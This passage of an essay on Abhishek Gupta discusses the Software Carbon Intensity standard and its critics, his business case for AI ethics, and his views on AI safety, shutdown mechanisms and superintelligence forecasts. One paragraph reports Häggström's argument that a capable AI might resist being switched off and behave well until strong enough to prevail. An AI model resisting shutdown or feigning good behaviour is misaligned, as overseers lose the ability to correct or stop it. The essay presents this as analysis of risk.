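- **M** is the software's share of embodied carbon, the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, in grams.
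- **R** is the functional unit, such as one user, one request or one minute of use.

Suppose a service uses 100 kWh of electricity with emissions of 400 grams per kWh, which comes to 40,000 grams. Its share of the hardware's emissions adds 5,000 grams. If it handles one million requests in that time, its score is 45,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.045 grams per request.

The software's share of the emissions from making and scrapping a server depends on how much of the server it reserves and for how long. If those emissions total 1,000 kilograms and the server lasts four years, reserving the whole server for one hour accounts for about 28 grams.

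Carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates do not lower the score. A team can lower it only by using less energy, using less hardware, or running on cleaner electricity. This is probably the best decision in the standard, because a company can't improve its score by paying someone else to plant trees.

The method became an international standard in March 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024). After Gupta's death, the foundation extended it to AI under Richardson and Navveen Balani of the consultancy Accenture. The extension has one score for the company that develops a model and another for those who use it, according to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*. The foundation approved it in December 2025, and the timeline in the Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*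 put its submission to ISO in the second quarter of 2026.

The functional unit for a language model can be the token, which is a word or piece of a word. But a model that takes twice as many tokens to answer a question can have a lower score per token and still emit more carbon per answer.

### Can the score fall while emissions rise?

The main objection to the standard is that a service's total emissions can rise even as its score improves. If the service above halves its score to 0.0225 grams per request but its traffic grows to three million requests, its total emissions rise from 45 to 67.5 kilograms. The improvement may contribute to the growth in traffic, since software that uses less energy is cheaper to run. *Efficiency Is Not Enough*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues more broadly that efficiency alone will not make machine learning environmentally sustainable.

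The foundation replies that companies already had carbon totals, but engineers could do nothing with them. The Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure software's carbon footprint?* describes a developer who spends weeks making code more efficient and sees no change in the company's annual figure. A rate shows whether the new version is better than the old one.

That is a good reason to give engineers a rate, but it doesn't justify giving the public nothing else. The specification requires a company to disclose its score, its method and which parts of the system it counted, but not the number of requests or users, which would let readers work out the total. Disclosing that number too would address much of the objection with very little extra effort.

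The SCI standard is much better suited to comparing two versions of the same program than to comparing software from different companies. Gupta wrote in *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI)* that he hoped customers could compare all kinds of software "no matter their industry". But each company chooses its own functional unit and system boundary, and it may use estimates where it lacks measurements. A bank's score per transaction, for example, can't be used to judge whether a video service is greener.

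The foundation reports that Autostrade per l'Italia, an Italian motorway operator, cut emissions by an average of 15.1% across 60 applications with help from the software firm CAST. CAST estimated in another case that four person-days of fixes would save 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year. Accenture calculated 0.025 grams per request for an application with 890,000 requests a month, or only about 22 kilograms a month. These results are encouraging, but they come from organisations that promote the standard or sell related services.

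### Microsoft, BCG and the business case

Gupta's work on the standard is the clearest link between these ideas and his jobs. He began it while at Microsoft, and the Green Software Foundation later listed him as a chair affiliated with BCG. According to the foundation's *Measure What Matters*, Microsoft has since included the score in its sustainability guidance for Azure cloud customers. BCG's *2024 Green Software Foundation London Summit* also recommends the score. Much less is public about his work on Microsoft's responsible AI board or with BCG's clients, so it is unclear whether he got either company to use anything like the exchange or the grid.

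He also planned a book called *Actionable AI Ethics*, which does not seem to have come out. The NSCAI submission links to a website of the same name, where he had posted a summary of a paper on tools for assessing algorithms.

Gupta often argued that ethics is good for business. In the NSCAI submission he wanted to persuade managers that responsible AI was no barrier to their goals. In the 2021 essay he said that greener systems save money in most cases, and that even where the savings are unclear, a company can gain an advantage by changing early. A consultant who advises companies on adopting AI has an interest in making this argument, because clients would rather hear it than be told to abandon a profitable product.

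He wrote both while he was at Microsoft, so the argument can't have come from his job at BCG, although Microsoft also sells AI. The claim about savings is plausible for energy, because a program that needs less computing usually costs less to run. It is weaker for the rest of ethics, because asking people for consent to use their data, or dropping a system that harms a small group, may cost money without saving any.

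The carbon standard is some evidence that commercial interests did not decide everything. Large technology companies like to advertise their purchases of renewable energy, and *SECure* had warned that such claims could be "green-washing". The standard gives no credit for those purchases, even though Microsoft and Google help to steer the foundation that publishes it. Gupta's plan for ethics has no rule as strict, and a manager who adopted the plan only because it was profitable would have little reason to continue once it stopped being profitable.

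## Where did Gupta stand on AI safety and the risks of advanced AI?

Gupta worked on keeping AI systems secure and making sure people could switch them off when they failed. He wrote far less about the risk of a very capable AI escaping human control. In January 2021, his team told the NSCAI that superintelligence was distant and perhaps unlikely. By late 2023, he had co-authored a paper warning that some near-future models could be too dangerous to release openly.

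### The dispute over which risks come first

People in AI ethics mostly prioritize harm that AI is already doing, while people in AI safety mostly prioritize the dangers of much more capable future systems. Their quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter. As CSET's *Worth Knowing* reported, the letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and warned of a "loss of control of our civilization". Critics in AI ethics replied that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*, argue that the two camps have more in common than their stereotypes of each other suggest.

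Much of the argument between AI ethics and AI safety is about attention. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics, who feared that talk of doomsday would crowd out their concerns. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathises more with AI safety, cites two early, inconclusive studies that suggest otherwise. In one, AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the letter, though much else changed that year. In the other, people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support work on AI ethics.

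### What the institute said in 2020 and 2021

Three years before the letter, the institute had already called the divide "artificial" in its *Research summary* (2020) of a paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, two researchers on AI and society. The summary is unsigned, so it is evidence of the institute's view but not necessarily of Gupta's.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in their paper that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate matters: how capable the AI is, how extreme its effects are, how certain they are, and how long they last. A problem can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another. Police use of face recognition, for example, needs only existing technology but could change the balance of power between a state and its citizens for generations. The institute agreed that a simple split hides such problems and makes it harder for researchers to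 notice useful work in the other camp. It also welcomed Prunkl and Whittlestone's request that researchers explain their aims more rigorously.

Ten months later, in the NSCAI submission's comments on communicating with the public, Montreal AI Ethics Institute staff recommended dispelling "unwarranted misrepresentations" of superintelligence and the threats from it, "given how distant and perhaps unlikely it is". They also asked agencies to help the public break away from the "trope" of killer robots. Gupta signed the submission's introduction and was its main contact, so he was answerable for both remarks, whether or not he drafted them.

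Members of the public had raised superintelligence at the institute's workshop in September 2020, concerned that the commission had not explained how agencies would address it. The wording leaves unclear whether they meant the exaggerated stories or the threat itself. If they meant the threat, the institute's advice that the government reassure them fits poorly with Gupta's idea of civic competence, because they had asked how the government would handle a danger.

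Someone can want researchers on present and future risks to cooperate and still consider one future risk unlikely. Certainty is one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four scales, so their scheme allows for that judgement. The institute also had a fair point about misrepresentation. Its *AI Ethics Brief #112*, from October 2022, included a summary of research warning that people sometimes take science fiction for fact and lose touch with what the technology is really like.

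The positions differ on what to do about a risk that nobody can estimate well. Staff gave no date, probability or source for "distant and perhaps unlikely", although the institute had praised a paper that asked for more rigour. They also judged superintelligence only by its likelihood, while their own grid for engineers counts severity too. Losing control of a superintelligence would be about as severe as a problem can get, so even a small probability could have justified some attention under that grid.

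### Switching systems off and locking them down

The submission was much closer to AI safety when it discussed systems that already existed. Gupta's team wanted "clear mechanisms for disengaging and deactivating the system when things go wrong". That meant building backup modes that work without the AI. If a hospital's software for ranking patients by urgency began to fail, staff would need a simpler procedure they could switch to immediately. The team noted that the US military already designed many weapons systems this way and suggested borrowing its principles.

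The team also noted that shutting a system down can be dangerous if the person who takes over isn't ready. They cited Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and an ill-prepared crew had to fly the plane. So they wanted agencies to train operators to understand how a system's parts interact and to recognise their own biases.

They also warned that AI tends to smooth out small errors while making large, catastrophic ones much more likely. They offered no evidence for this, but it was their reason for proposing a "bug bounty", a scheme that would collect reports of failures in one place and draw on experts across government to fix them. They asked officials to consider whether to use AI where a simpler model does nearly as well, and to stop talking about an "arms race". Many people in AI safety also worry about racing, because competitors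 in a hurry may take less care. The commission's final report nevertheless urged the United States to win a technological competition with China.

Some AI safety groups also want people to be able to override a system's harmful decisions. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* backed this and several other proposals from AI ethics researchers. The center is a non-profit best known for warning about human extinction from AI, so this is one of the clearest cases in which AI safety and AI ethics groups asked for the same thing.

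However, an ordinary off switch only works if the system doesn't resist. Häggström argues that a very capable AI might, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running. An AI that understood this would have a reason to stop people from turning it off, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Häggström concedes that nobody has proved this, but if it is right, the backup modes that suit a faulty hospital program would not be enough. The submission has no proposal for that case, which its authors thought was remote.

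Gupta's most technical work in this area was on security. He and Erick Galinkin, a security researcher, presented *Green Lighting ML* (2020) at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They started from the problem that the people who build a model often hand it to other engineers to run, and those engineers may not know its weaknesses. An attacker might steal the model or work out private details of its training data.

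Gupta and Galinkin organised these threats under three standard aims of computer security: confidentiality (keeping the model and its data secret), integrity (preventing tampering with them) and availability (keeping the service running). They wanted automated tools to check a model against such threats before it goes into use, so that the check would add little work to the handover. This approach also matters for advanced AI, because a stolen model is outside its maker's control. But a model could pass all these checks and still pursue a goal its makers never intended.

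The institute's 2020 submission to the Partnership on AI dealt with an earlier stage, when researchers decide whether to publish work that others could misuse. Gupta and his co-authors, Camylle Lanteigne and Victoria Heath, recommended tools to guide that decision, a network of peers to consult, and compulsory statements on a paper's likely effects on society. They also suggested letting authors exceed the usual page limit so that they would have room for both their results and a discussion of harm.

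They acknowledged that strict rules might hold back innovation or create a "black market" for AI research. Impact statements have a further problem, because the researchers who write them are usually experts in their method and not in how a criminal or an army might use it, and they have every reason to want their paper published. Consulting peers helps more, if those peers are free to advise against publication.

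### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Gupta's broadest statement on safety is *The Social Contract for AI* (2020), which he wrote with Mirka Snyder Caron. They argued that society makes a kind of contract with a new technology when enough people agree to adopt it. For AI, they thought this required four conditions:

1. a purpose that society accepts
2. a safe and responsible method
3. a level of risk that society is aware of and accepts
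4. an outcome that benefits society

They warned that reckless adoption could cause a backlash against companies and universities lasting decades, and could seriously harm society as well.

The condition on risk is the hardest to apply, because someone has to set the level of risk and find out whether people accept it. A company that develops a powerful model gets most of the profit, while a serious accident could hurt people in other countries who never used it. Leaving the decision to the company would therefore defeat the purpose of a contract. A national government has a better claim to decide, but it can't consent on behalf of foreigners.

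Gupta's writing on civic competence suggests he would have wanted an informed public to decide. But people can only knowingly accept a risk if someone discusses the risk and its uncertainty with them.

### After ChatGPT

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's first reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, was measured. *AI Ethics Brief #115* included an article on how such models could improve chatbots, which also warned that the models invented scientific facts and repeated discriminatory ideas. The same issue summarized two papers that apply safety engineering to AI. One presented a framework for finding hazards in models that write code and listed "alignment problems" among the models' limitations, meaning that a model may not do what its users intend.

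Gupta's own comments in 2023 were mostly about governance. A journalist asked him whether AI companies would repeat the mistakes of social media by releasing products before dealing with their harms. He answered that "we are struggling with similar, if not identical, issues." The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted his remarks in Brief #125. He thought AI was spreading more widely than earlier technologies and having deeper effects. He also described conflict inside companies between business teams and the privacy and legal teams, and said people needed to anticipate how the problems would change.

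The comparison is a good argument for acting early. It is less helpful on the most extreme risks. The damage from social media built up over years and governments could still respond to it late, but AI safety researchers fear a failure that would leave no chance to correct it afterward.

When Gupta wrote about growing AI capabilities, he tended to focus on human managers. In February 2023 he, Emily Dardaman of BCG's research institute and two colleagues published an essay on which people companies should consult about AI. They wrote that as capabilities grow, more people would be "in the crosshairs of leaders' decisions" (BCG, 2023). That August he wrote *Beware the Emergence of Shadow AI* for Tech Policy Press, one of several articles on the subject listed on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Press* page. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. The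 problem is mundane, but it undermines his own plan for deactivating systems, because people can't switch off tools they don't know about.

Gupta came closest to the concerns of AI safety in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, November 2023), a paper he co-wrote on what happens when a company lets anyone download and modify a powerful general-purpose model. Outsiders can then inspect the model and build on it, and fewer decisions rest with a handful of companies. But people can also remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the model. Seger and colleagues concluded that openness had served most software well, but that some models likely to arrive soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They recommended that developers not open-source such models, at least at first, and look for other ways to share them.

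Gupta is the last of 22 authors, who also include Dardaman, so it's unclear from the paper how much of the argument was his. But he agreed to sign it, and it gives far more weight to extreme risks from near-future AI than the 2021 submission did. The two are consistent, because a model can help someone build a weapon without being anywhere near superintelligent. Gupta didn't turn against openness in general, either. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, listed him as a member of the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI.

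In May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence open letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). At a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on AI safety (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). Gupta does not seem to have published a view on either open letter or on the summit, and none of the Brief's 2023 issue titles in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Sitemap* mentions them.

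The closest available evidence of Gupta's view is a light-hearted interview he gave to Tech Brew's *Coworking* column that June. He said his job was "taming machines and the humans building those machines", so that people would not end up serving machines. He added, "more seriously", that his work was about ethical, safe and inclusive systems. He also called Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, one of his heroes. Hassabis had just signed the statement on extinction, but Gupta praised his excitement about scientific discovery and did not mention risk.

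Gupta's appointments dealt more directly with safety and security than most of his articles did. He was a fellow at UNIDIR and, according to his own list of talks, had taken part in a 2020 webinar on the technology of lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2021 he spoke on a UNIDIR panel about gender bias in military AI. A biased weapons system could kill the wrong people, so present harm and physical danger are hard to separate in military AI.

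He was also a technical expert and member at the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which companies, universities and non-profits helped the government's standards agency develop tests and guidelines for AI. His membership is weak evidence of what he believed about advanced AI, because more than 200 organisations joined the consortium at its launch and they disagreed widely about which risks mattered.

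### How the 2021 judgement looks in late 2026

Forecasts have changed a great deal since Gupta's team called superintelligence distant. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "Minimal AGI", Legg means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can.

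That is a much lower bar than superintelligence, so Legg's estimate does not directly contradict the submission. However, Häggström points out that progress may become many times faster once AI can do AI research as well as people. If it does, superintelligence could follow soon after general intelligence, so a forecast of general intelligence within two years is also a reason to prepare for superintelligence.

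A sceptic can point to how much ordinary work AI still fails at. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. But the best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, so the index is also evidence of very fast progress.

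"Distant" is therefore hard to defend now, though "perhaps unlikely" is still an open question. The guess was more reasonable when Gupta's team made it. Häggström notes that estimates in 2020 and 2021 usually ran to decades, and that the most respected analysis of the time gave a median about 30 years away. But opinion already varied widely. In a 2011 interview, Legg had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

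Gupta died before most of this evidence appeared, and he may well have changed his mind by then. The advice in the 2021 comment was weaker than the guess it accompanied. Experts disagreed so widely that agencies would have done better to tell the public how uncertain the forecasts were.
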